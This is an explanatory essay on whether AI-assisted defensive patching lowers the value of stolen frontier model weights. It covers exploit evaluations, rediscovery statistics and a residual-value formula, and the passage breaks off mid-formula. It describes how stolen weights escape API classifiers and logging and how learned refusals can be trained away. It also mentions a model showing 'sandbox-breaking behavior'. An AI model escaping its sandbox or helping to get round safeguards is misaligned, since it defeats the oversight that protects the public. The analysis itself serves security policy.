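# Whether defenders' use of AI to find and fix software flaws lowers the value of stolen model weights

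## Software flaws, patches and what a thief gets with a model's weights

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is an error in a program that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not permit, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. Finding these errors used to take skilled people weeks. Since early 2026, the strongest AI models have done much of this work with little human help, and they can also write attacks that exploit the flaws they find. This gives spies and criminals a reason to steal the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer.

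People who write and maintain software can also use AI models to find and fix flaws in their own code. A thief can't exploit a flaw on a machine where it has already been fixed, so a stolen model might lose value as defenders fix the flaws it could find. How much value it loses, and how soon, depends on which flaws each side finds, who finds them first, and how long fixes take to reach the machines the thief wants to attack.

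### The life of one flaw

wolfSSL is an open-source cryptography library, a package of code that other programs borrow to encrypt connections and to check who is at the other end. Billions of devices use it. At some point a mistake got into its code, and the mistake travelled with the library into other people's products.

In the first half of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, found the mistake and wrote an exploit for it, meaning working code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's first update on a programme that gave selected firms early use of the model for defence, reported that the exploit let an attacker forge certificates. Browsers and apps use these digital documents to check that a website belongs to the bank it names. With a forged certificate, a criminal could run a fake bank site that looked genuine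 to visitors.

People do most of the work that follows a discovery like this. Anthropic, or a security firm working with it, reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is, checks whether a fix already exists and writes privately to the maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after an open-source project. The maintainers write a fix, called a patch. By long-standing custom, the finder keeps the details private for 90 days or, if a patch arrives sooner, for about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it.

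The wolfSSL flaw now has a number, CVE-2026-5194. A CVE is the public identifier and record that a disclosed vulnerability receives. The record lists the publication date, the companies whose products have the flaw, its severity, the type of error and usually the finder (Mosk, 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*). CVEs are therefore the main source for counting flaws, though the count runs somewhat low. By late May 2026, maintainers had patched 75 of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, but only 65 of those 75 had a public advisory.

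A patch protects a device only once it is running on that device, so the same flaw can be fixed on one device and still be exploitable on another. Patching a software library takes an extra step, because the maker of each product that uses the library has to build the corrected version into its own update before device owners can install it.

An attacker can come in at any stage, and the name for the flaw changes with the stage. While its maker has published no fix, a vulnerability that attackers can use is a zero-day. Had a spy agency found the wolfSSL error a year before Mythos Preview did, it would have held a zero-day against the devices that ran the faulty code, and it could have gone on using it quietly. Once the flaw is public, usually with a fix, it becomes an n-day, still open on every system that nobody has updated. (Anthropic did not report any real attack that used CVE-2026-5194.)

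Researchers who work from public records can't see the flaws that spy agencies keep secret, so they go by the date a flaw became public. Mosk counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers were already exploiting it on that date. This definition misses flaws that attackers know about but nobody else has noticed, which are the kind a thief with a stolen model would hope to find.

Publishing a flaw alerts attackers as well as the owners who need to update. Mosk cites a 2012 measurement by Bilge and Dumitras, who found that attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. Flaws discovered through an attack stay unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 after discovery, according to figures that Mosk takes from Jibunoh and colleagues. A mean that far above the median implies that some stay unpatched for much longer.

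### What a copy of the weights gives that API access does not

Most people who use a strong model have API access but no access to its weights. Their requests go to the developer's servers, where the developer can filter them, log them and cut the user off. A thief can run a stolen copy without any of these controls.

Much of the protection on Anthropic's current models sits outside the weights. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but its classifiers, which screen for dangerous use, block high-risk tasks such as writing exploits or penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission to test its security). An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked cybersecurity requests instead, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives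 with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organisations that Anthropic has vetted can apply for Mythos, which they still use through the API but with fewer cyber safeguards. A thief who copied the weights behind Fable would, as far as an outsider can tell, have Mythos.

One kind of safeguard is part of the weights themselves. OpenAI describes its cyber protection as several layers: refusals the model learned in training, system-level classifiers, offline detection, and the disruption of threats. Of these, only the learned refusals are in the model file, and anyone who holds the weights can remove them by training the model further. People have done this to open-weight models (those whose weights anyone may download) for years. A thief can also train the model to be better at attacking a particular kind of system.

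Privacy probably matters as much as the missing filters. A hacker who finds a flaw through an API leaves a record of the search, which the model's developer could in principle notice, then close the account and warn the software's maker. Someone running a stolen copy on their own machines leaves the developer no such record. Any flaw the copy finds stays a zero-day until somebody else finds it or an attack reveals it.

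A stolen copy also lets a thief bypass the developer's restrictions on who can use the model. Anthropic offers no service in China or Russia, and in September 2025, as Mosk recounts, it extended the ban to companies with majority owners in unsupported regions, wherever they operate. Attackers already have a way around such rules. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) about "illegal API resellers" who supply them. But a reseller's customer still sends requests through the developer's servers and filters, and can lose the account at any moment.

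### What the thief still has to supply

The weights are a large file of numbers and do nothing by themselves. A thief needs computing power to run them, and for the most capable models that means data-centre hardware.

The amount of computing used per attack gives some idea of what it would cost to run a stolen model. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute let the model use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) on each attempt at a simulated network attack, and results were still improving at that limit. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written for Mythos 5.2, so 100 million tokens would cost between $800 and $4,000. A thief would pay for machines and electricity instead, and would probably run the model less efficiently. A state intelligence service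 could easily afford this. A small criminal group might have more trouble finding enough suitable hardware than paying for any single attack.

The thief also needs software around the model, often called a harness or scaffold, which feeds it code, gives it tools and tracks its results. Anthropic's harness helps the model map a codebase, start sub-agents to scan the parts, sort the findings and write reports. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that its testers' simple scaffold understated what models could do. Still, the harness looks like the easiest gap to fill. Anthropic gives its tools only to qualifying customers, but Cisco has published the specification for a similar system, and the NCSC says attackers are already using hacking frameworks built for authorised testing.

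How much the operator's skill matters is harder to judge. Finding a flaw takes surprisingly little skill. Mosk describes a model that takes a short instruction and a program, identifies places where the code might fail, tests them and returns a report with a working exploit. Getting into a real company and staying there unnoticed is a different task, for which an operator who knows when to hold the model back may be very valuable.

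Finally, the thief needs targets. An exploit for wolfSSL is useful only against a reachable system that runs the faulty version and holds something the thief wants. Defenders' repairs remove targets by fixing flaws on particular systems.

### Why this became pressing in 2026

The AI Security Institute says the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks two years before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. The institute tests models partly with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. Mosk notes that Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking, and that the ability came with better reasoning about code and greater autonomy.

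Exercises of this kind test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion involves many steps across many machines. The institute built "The Last Ones" to simulate a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of "Cooling Tower", a second practice network focused on industrial control systems.

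These targets were easy to attack because the model started with access to the network, faced no active defenders, and was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but it could not say whether the model could do the same to well-defended ones.

The widely quoted figure of 3 in 10 is also slightly out of date, but because it is too low. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that there were two versions of Mythos Preview. The early internal version was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, and the version given to defenders in Anthropic's programme was much stronger. When the institute tested a newer version, it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A thief who copied the early version would have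 got a model that was noticeably worse at hacking.

The institute's trend estimates support the same conclusion. It measures the length of task, in expert working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the revised trend by a wide margin. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks in the set, each of which the institute rates at eight hours or more, so the test could no longer measure the limit of its ability.

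By autumn, the effect was visible in ordinary software maintenance. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, according to NCSC chief executive Richard Horne, quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). As of early November, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation.

### Where the models stand in December 2026

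Anthropic at first kept Mythos Preview from the public because it judged that no existing safeguards were good enough. About two months later, in June, the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, date from November. Pogorelec reports that in an Anthropic test of how many of 1,829 published vulnerabilities a model can rediscover, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. The score only imperfectly predicts how well a model finds new flaws, because its training data may have included descriptions of some of the old ones.

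OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the more striking result, on a harder network called Zero Energy. The AI Security Institute spent five months building it, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both models broke through in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before.

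The institute ran these tests with the cyber safeguards off, so they are a rather good guide to what a thief could do with GPT-6.2 Astra's weights, though not to what a member of the public can do with the model. Thesis9 noted in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that the tests also favored the model because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave it a head start.

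Models have more difficulty with real products. The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier of the two Astra models found and exploited several zero-days, some in widely deployed software and mobile systems. However, it didn't solve most of the medium and hard challenges, or any in the top tier.

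Open-weight models are some months behind all of these, but they already offer most of what a thief wants, for free and with no provider to log their use or cut off access. The NCSC has seen a rise in AI-assisted incidents since September. The attackers seem to manage well enough with cheap open models and resold API accounts, and the agency says that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. Stolen weights would help such attackers only to the extent that the stolen model is better than the best one they could download.

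## The argument that defenders can outdate a stolen model

An attacker's stock of zero-days consists of the flaws it has found, minus the ones defenders have found too. That subtraction comes from *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a researcher who had studied Mythos Preview with Epoch AI. If a thief and the defenders run similar models over the same code, they should find many of the same flaws, and the subtraction should leave little. To conclude from this that a stolen model soon loses most of its value for hacking, one needs six premises:

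1. Defenders' models find the flaws that the thief's model would find.
2. Defenders find them before the thief can use them.
3. Someone writes a fix for each flaw.
4. The owners of the vulnerable machines install the fix.
5. All this holds on the systems the thief wants to attack, and not just on well-kept ones.
6. Little of the stolen model's value to an attacker lies outside finding new flaws.

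To protect a machine from a flaw, defenders have to find the flaw, fix it and get the fix installed on that machine. A failure at any step leaves the thief a way in. The argument also needs its last premise, because even if defenders closed every flaw, the thief would still have a model that can log in with a stolen password and move through a network.

### Who makes the argument

Most people who make this argument are discussing whether to restrict access to strong models or whether AI will eventually favour defenders, so its application to stolen weights is usually an inference.

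The mildest version of the argument is that defenders gain only time. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes early access to the model as a "head start" for defenders. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* also says that restricting release "only buys time", because OpenAI and Google will probably build similar models and Chinese companies have repeatedly caught up within months. This version is no reason to guard weights less, because a theft would end the head start early.

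Others expect defenders to gain a lasting advantage. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release after scanning its code with an early version of Mythos Preview. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla argues that attackers had an advantage when only people could find certain flaws, because an attacker could spend months of expert work on one bug while defenders had to cover everything. That advantage shrinks once a machine can find the same flaws cheaply. Mozilla also reports having seen no AI-found bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and concludes that the defects are finite and that defenders can now find them all. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier endorsed this view conditionally, writing that the technology favours defenders if they can patch and get the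 patches to users quickly.

In April 2026, Anthropic hoped for a "durable advantage" for defenders, and by June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it hoped for a "permanent advantage". But the company still makes new partners meet its security requirements before they get access.

Tom Uren, who writes a security newsletter on Lawfare, goes furthest. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), he calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on securing systems instead. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* makes a related complaint that Washington and the industry spend heavily on restricting access while underfunding resilience.

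Uren's conclusion sounds like an extreme form of Mozilla's, but where Mozilla expects the flaws to disappear, Uren expects everyone to soon have a model as good as the secret one. That could happen even if nobody patched anything. Uren also concedes that the open-weight model Kimi 2.5 was weaker than its American rivals at finding and exploiting flaws, a gap that stolen weights would fill.

### An earlier model of the race

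Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense Defense Balance Scale*, wrote the subtraction down as mathematics well before language models could find flaws. They define a zero-day as a vulnerability that the attacker has discovered and the defender has not. Let N be the number of flaws in the defender's systems, and A and D the effort that attacker and defender put into searching, in units that each yield one expected discovery. As long as neither side has enough effort to find everything, the attacker can expect this many zero-days:

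A × (N − D) / N

Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides search equally hard. With one unit of effort each, the attacker expects to find 0.9 zero-days. With five units each, it expects 2.5, with nine it expects 0.9 again, and with ten it expects none. Better search tools therefore help the attacker at first, because two random searches of a large space rarely find the same flaws. They help the defender later, when so few flaws remain unfound that the defender has also found nearly all of those the attacker finds.

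The LessWrong post describes the same shift as a move from "sparse" to "dense" search. Its author guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70 to 80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed, and infers that no later model will find as many old flaws.

Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found the particular flaws that defenders find, so defenders' searches barely reduce attackers' supply of flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this for low levels of effort but reject it for high ones. Their model assumes that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are uncorrelated and that nobody adds new flaws during the search. They note that highly optimised tools might well find the same flaws for both sides, which would favour the defender.

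### A formula for what the thief keeps

Garfinkel and Dafoe count a flaw as closed once the defender knows about it. In practice somebody still has to write the fix and somebody else has to install it, so an estimate of what remains for the thief needs two more terms:

Remaining value = the sum, over all flaws the thief can find, of v × (1 − r × s × a)

Here *v* is what the flaw would be worth to the thief if nobody ever fixed it, *r* is the chance that defenders found it first, *s* is the chance that a fix then shipped, and *a* is the share of the thief's targets that installed the fix.

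An example with invented numbers shows how slowly the product grows. Suppose defenders find 60% of the flaws first (r = 0.6), ship fixes for half of those (s = 0.5), and get 70% of targets to install the fixes (a = 0.7). The product is 0.21, so the thief keeps 79% of the value. If defenders found every flaw first and changed nothing else, the thief would still keep 65%. If they instead shipped a fix for every flaw they found, the thief would keep 58%. To cut the thief's share to 10% with three equal terms, each would have to be about 0.97.

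The sum counts each flaw separately because good results on one kind of system are weak evidence about another. In another example with invented numbers, a browser flaw is worth 1 to the thief and a flaw in an industrial controller is worth 4. For the browser, r is 0.9 and s and a are both 0.95, so the thief loses 81% of the flaw's value. For the controller, r is 0.3, s is 0.5 and a is 0.1, so the thief loses 1.5%. The thief keeps 83% of the two flaws' combined value. A low a is realistic for industrial equipment. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper from the think tank IAPS, cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations running such systems applied patches monthly or more often.

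Adding up values is a simplification. A thief with one target may need only one way in. If the thief knows of ten flaws in that target, and each has a 90% chance of having been fixed, independently of the others, there is still a 65% chance that at least one works. But many attacks need several flaws in a row. An attack on Firefox typically combines a bug in the code that draws web pages with a bug in the sandbox that contains it, and fixing either bug stops the attack. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that each further action an attacker takes gives the defender another chance to notice.

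### Why r depends on where the thief looks

The value of r should be the chance that defenders found a flaw first, given that the thief's model has found it or could find it. The share of all flaws that defenders have found is the wrong measure, because the thief chooses where to search.

If both sides use the same model on the same code, r could be much higher than the overall share, but it is close to zero if the thief searches code that no defender has scanned, however many flaws defenders have fixed elsewhere. The author's 70 to 80% for Mythos Preview covers only the code it reviewed, so it can't be used as r for a thief who searches other code.

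One precedent is fuzzing, an older automated method that feeds a program large amounts of odd input until it crashes. Attackers and defenders who fuzz the same code in the same way find much the same bugs. According to *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, attackers know this and concentrate on the parts of the code that nobody fuzzes. The public fuzzing service OSS-Fuzz publishes reports on which parts those are.

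A thief with stolen weights could do the same, and would have some idea where to look, because Anthropic has named many of the companies with early access. A state with plenty of computing power wouldn't need to stockpile flaws. IAPS expects such states will be able to train and run specialised systems that find flaws in a target's software on demand. Against such a thief, a high r across the world's popular programs offers the target little protection. Where both sides do search the same code, only measurement can show how high r is.

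### How the terms change with time

On the day of the theft, r, s and a may all be small for the flaws the stolen model is about to find. They grow as defenders keep scanning, maintainers work through their reports and owners update their software. The 79% in the example therefore describes a single moment, and the same thief would keep less a year later.

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, fitted curves to data from before the current models. Patches already existed for 78% of flaws when they became public, but installation was slow, and only about half of systems had a patch after 100 days. Their curve puts a at roughly 0.19 after 30 days and 0.92 after a year. With r held at an invented 0.6 and s at 0.9, the thief keeps about 90% of the value after a month, 73% after 100 days and 50% after a year. Further installation after that reduces the value very little,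 because nearly all of the remaining value comes from flaws that defenders never found or fixed.

The old data are probably too pessimistic for software that updates itself and about right, or even too optimistic, for equipment that rarely gets an update. They also rest on the assumption that attackers need time to write exploits. Because of that delay, the share of systems open to attack through a given flaw in Lohn and Jackson's calculation peaks at 41% on day 55, then falls to 8.5% after a year. A model that writes exploits in hours removes that delay. CSET's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a summary of the same work, reports that if exploits and patches both appeared instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than without either technology. Writing patches faster can't make up for faster exploits when installation is the main delay.

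Early use of a stolen model also matters more than the formula implies, because a patch blocks new intruders but doesn't remove those already inside. A spy agency that broke in during the first week may keep its access long after the flaw is fixed. A numerical example in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) illustrates that the balance can shift even when attackers and defenders progress equally.

### Value compared with what?

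The value v should count only what the stolen weights offer beyond the open-weight models, resold API accounts and purchased exploits that the thief could use anyway.

The value of the theft therefore depends on which flaws defenders fix. Suppose a stolen model can find 100 equally valuable flaws in a target's software and a free model can find 70 of them, so the theft gives the attacker 30 more. If defenders scan widely with ordinary tools and fix only those 70, they make the target much safer but don't reduce the value of the theft. To reduce it, they must fix some of the other 30, and they will probably need a model about as good as the stolen one to find them.

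A stolen model also loses value to its thief as alternatives improve, even if defenders do nothing. In spring 2026, IAPS estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones and could match Mythos Preview by November or sooner. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of that class within 6 to 12 months. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* cites work by security researcher Niels Provos that came close to frontier results by putting a good harness around the model. The resulting loss of value shouldn't be credited to patching, and it doesn't make the public safer, because more attackers can then do what only the thief could do before.

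### What patching leaves untouched

The formula covers flaws in software as it exists on one date. Programmers keep writing more software, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* warns that AI coding assistants can introduce new flaws into widely used applications. Mozilla's developers also qualify the claim that defects are finite, saying that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand and that bugs could then multiply faster than anyone finds them.

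In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove that, in a model of testing and repair, whether defenders can cover every weak point depends on whether the system keeps growing. Their paper is about attacks on AI systems, but the reasoning also applies to software flaws. If the number of weak points is fixed, each has some minimum chance of discovery in every round, and repairs work and last, then defenders eventually cover them all. With 1,000 weak points and a 5% chance per round, their bound gives 99% confidence of full coverage after 231 rounds. If the system grows without limit, defenders still reach each weak point eventually, but there may always be another one uncovered, and a patient attacker can keep looking for it. The obvious response is to scan code before release, as some of Anthropic's partners already do.

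The omission of N-days is more awkward, because defenders create them by fixing flaws. An attacker can compare the program before and after a patch and work out the flaw, including one that the attacker would never have found alone. The formula treats a published fix only as a loss to the thief. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how well Anthropic's models do this. They gave each model 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the advisories or the maintainers' tests. Mythos Preview turned 8 of them into working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. The median wait between the public fix and the Firefox release that contained it was 19 days.

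Given 21 Windows kernel patches and no source code, Mythos Preview built 8 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. The Firefox tests used the JavaScript engine outside the full browser, and a real campaign needs more than an exploit. Still, the comparison between models matters most for theft. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.8, built two of the Firefox exploits and none of the Windows ones, even with its safeguards off. Stolen Mythos weights would therefore have given an attacker in June 2026 a large advantage in exploiting publicly known flaws.

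That advantage could be valuable because attackers currently leave most known flaws alone. About 4,000 vulnerabilities received a "critical" rating in 2025, while the US cybersecurity agency CISA added only around 240 to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* attributes the difference mostly to attackers' shortage of time, which a good exploit-writing model would ease.

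Many intrusions don't need a software flaw, and patching doesn't stop an attacker who has a valid password. *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, by the security consultancy TrustedSec, lists stolen passwords, phishing and weak identity checks among most organisations' ordinary problems. Hive Security (2026) cites Verizon's annual breach report as finding that attackers exploited a vulnerability in 31% of breaches. This was the most common way in, but more than two thirds of breaches didn't involve it. Criminals could steal passwords long before they had AI, though, so for this purpose stolen weights probably add little to what a free model offers.

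The use of a model to run the intrusion once inside is harder to dismiss. Uren describes a man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, often with vague prompts, and who kept his own résumé on the compromised server he attacked from. Attackers evidently don't need stolen frontier weights against weak targets, but the newest model can determine whether an attack on a strong target succeeds, as it did on the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network.

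Anthropic's Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's ability to build complete attack chains concerned them most, more than its ability to find flaws. Patching can break an attack chain that depends on a software flaw, but it doesn't fix a badly configured server or remove an employee's excess privileges. The LessWrong author expects zero-days to run out eventually, but thinks AI-run intrusions may stay a serious problem for a long time and could raise the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people tenfold or more. Defenders can use the same ability to find weak configurations in their own networks before attackers do. IAPS points out that such testing has been too expensive for most defenders, and that AI could make it affordable.

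## How often two searchers find the same flaw, and whether flaws run out

Rediscovery happens when two or more parties independently find the same vulnerability. The more common it is, the higher *r* is, the chance that defenders found a thief's flaw first. Researchers measured rediscovery long before AI models searched for flaws at scale. Their results range from under 1% to 40%, mostly because they measured different things.

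The yearly collision rate is the share of secretly held flaws that outsiders find and publish within a year. The duplicate share is the fraction of flaws reported to a software maker that more than one party reported. The argument about stolen weights depends on the overlap rate, which is the share of one searcher's finds that another searcher also finds.

Some invented numbers show the difference. A spy agency holds 100 secret flaws and outsiders publish 6 of them in a year, so the collision rate is 6%. A browser maker logs 1,000 flaws, 120 of which were each reported independently by two people, so the duplicate share is 12%. Two firms scan the same program. One finds 200 flaws, the other finds 150, and 30 appear on both lists, so the overlap rate is 15% if measured against the first firm's list and 20% if measured against the second's. An estimate of *r* has to measure the overlap against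 the thief's list.

### Exploits that somebody kept secret

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of RAND, a US research organisation, studied a private stock of 207 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, a kind of collection outsiders almost never see. They call the group that supplied the data only "BUSBY", and they think its stock resembles what a sophisticated state might hold.

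For each exploit, the researchers tried to establish when BUSBY found the flaw and whether anyone else had since made it public. Exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years before the flaw became public, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter lasted no more than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. No type of flaw or software clearly lasted longer than the others, but this analysis covered only 127 exploits and could easily have missed a real difference.

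The study's best-known figure is a collision rate of 5.76% a year. For each year, Ablon and Bogart counted the share of exploits in the stock that outsiders had disclosed, then removed those exploits before counting the next year. The 5.76% is the median across years. With 90-day windows the median was 0.87%, and with one window covering all 14 years the rate was about 40%. Any rate of this kind grows with the length of the window, so the wide range seems a weak reason to question the result's credibility, as analysts at Risk Based Security did in a critique on Flashpoint's site (2017). They also complained, fairly, that nobody else can check the data.

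A discovery rate of 5.76% a year doesn't fit well with an average life of 6.9 years. Ablon and Bogart estimated that average by assuming a constant risk of discovery, which would end 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or about 13.5%, of the surviving exploits each year, more than twice the published rate. Part of the gap probably comes from taking a median over very uneven years (the standard deviation was 6.79 percentage points). The lifetime estimate also leaves out "immortal" flaws, those in products that nobody maintains any more. The owner of a stock like BUSBY's should perhaps expect to lose between 6% and 14% of it a year to outside discovery.

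Ablon and Bogart compared a private stock of flaws with public disclosures. This is roughly the right comparison for a thief holding flaws that defenders are trying to find and fix. Governments deciding whether to keep a flaw secret would rather know the overlap between their own stock and a rival's, which could be higher or lower.

### Flaws that two people reported

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used records from four open-source projects and, for most of the projects, included only flaws of high or critical severity. Of the 2,679 flaws, 340 (12.7%) had at least two independent reporters.

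| Software | Years | Flaws in sample | Reported by two or more parties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

These numbers come from a revision in October 2017. The July version put the share at 15 to 20%, a figure people still quote. It relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's bug tracker, but Google's automatic fuzzing system had created many of those duplicates, and others came from one person reporting the same bug twice. For the revision, Herr and his co-authors checked the duplicates by hand and kept only flaws with two different reporters. They still count a flaw that Google's fuzzer and an outsider both found, which seems right, since attackers can run fuzzers too.

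The OpenSSL figure is almost certainly too low. OpenSSL is a cryptography library. A Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found its most famous flaw, Heartbleed, within days of each other in 2014, after it had been in the code for years. The project's records credit only the Google researcher, so Heartbleed doesn't count as a duplicate.

All four figures probably miss rediscoveries for another reason, which is that the records include a second finder only if the report arrives before the fix becomes public. After that, a new report earns nothing. One person connected with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that this window may last only seven days in open-source projects. The records also include some false rediscoveries, because bounty hunters sometimes report one bug under several names to collect twice.

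### Why the two answers differ

Herr and colleagues present their 10.8 to 21.9% as the chance of rediscovery within a year, and dispute that the true figure is as low as RAND's. But a duplicate share isn't really a one-year rate, because it depends on how long each flaw went unfixed, which varied from project to project.

Bounty hunters and developers of private exploits also search differently. Bounties draw many hunters to the same products, where many use the same tools and look for whatever they can find fastest. Private developers have good reason to search elsewhere. Ablon and Bogart suggest that they audit the most complex parts of a program, or in one researcher's words "the most annoying" ones. The developers' stock also contains only flaws that somebody turned into a working exploit, while a public tracker lists many that may be useless to an attacker.

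Herr and colleagues cite figures from the bounty company Bugcrowd that are consistent with this. Duplicates made up 16.9% of its most severe class of bugs and 28.1% of the next class down. A sensible thief will behave more like BUSBY than like a bounty hunter.

There is very little evidence from a real spy agency's stock of flaws. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Of five serious flaws in the leak, other people had already found and patched one, or 20%. Herr and colleagues warn against relying on that figure, because nobody knows what share of the agency's stock the five represent.

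### Are flaws sparse or dense?

Security researchers have argued for two decades about how many flaws software contains. In 2014 Dan Geer argued that flaws are few enough for the US government to corner the market by buying them. Bruce Schneier wrote the same year that he thought flaws were plentiful, so different searchers would rarely find the same ones.

If flaws are sparse, each fix removes a noticeable share of the flaws an attacker could find, and two thorough searchers will end up with nearly the same list. If flaws are dense, an attacker who loses one soon finds another, so fixing a few hundred hardly hinders the attacker.

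A low rate of rediscovery could mean either that flaws are dense or that they are very hard to find, as Ablon and Bogart point out. This distinction matters more now than it did in 2017. A much better search tool lets defenders find most flaws if there are few of them and they are well hidden. If flaws are dense, defenders also have to use that tool, and write fixes, on an enormous scale.

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* makes the best-known case that flaws are dense. He assumed that every undiscovered flaw in a program is equally likely to be found next. Under that assumption, the chance that someone rediscovers a given flaw is no higher than the share of all flaws that people ever find. And if searchers are using up the flaws, they should find new ones in a given release less often over time.

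He tested this on Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Fitted trend lines showed no statistically significant fall in the rate of discovery for any of them. When he pooled 1,391 flaws from many programs, which he expected to exaggerate any decline, he got a half-life of about two and a half years. He concluded that the data could not rule out an effectively endless supply of flaws. In that case, publishing a flaw mostly gives attackers something they would never have found.

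Even so, the simpler of the two curves Rescorla fitted to the pooled data gives each flaw about a 22% chance of discovery per year, which is not negligible, though he regarded it as an overestimate. In a mailing-list discussion of the paper, he called the extent of independent rediscovery an open question that hadn't received enough study (Rescorla, 2004).

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, used Microsoft's security bulletins to estimate how often searchers find the same flaw. Of 182 flaws from 2002 to 2004 for which Microsoft credited a finder, two or three people or teams had independently found at least 14, or 7.7%. He checked this against the finders' own reports and by writing to them. He also gave reasons to expect such overlap. Searchers use similar tools, and the security-critical part of a product may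 be small. When someone discovers a new kind of flaw or a neglected kind of target, others look there too. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 different flaws in graphics libraries. Ablon and Bogart's interviewees described the same habit.

Rescorla's assumption that every flaw is equally likely to be found is therefore wrong, as he partly conceded. He thought it likely that people repeatedly find some obvious flaws while the large number of other flaws hardly shrinks. This fits the human evidence better than either extreme, and it complicates any attempt to count the flaws that are left.

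### Estimating how many flaws are left

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, works for flaws if two parties search independently:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

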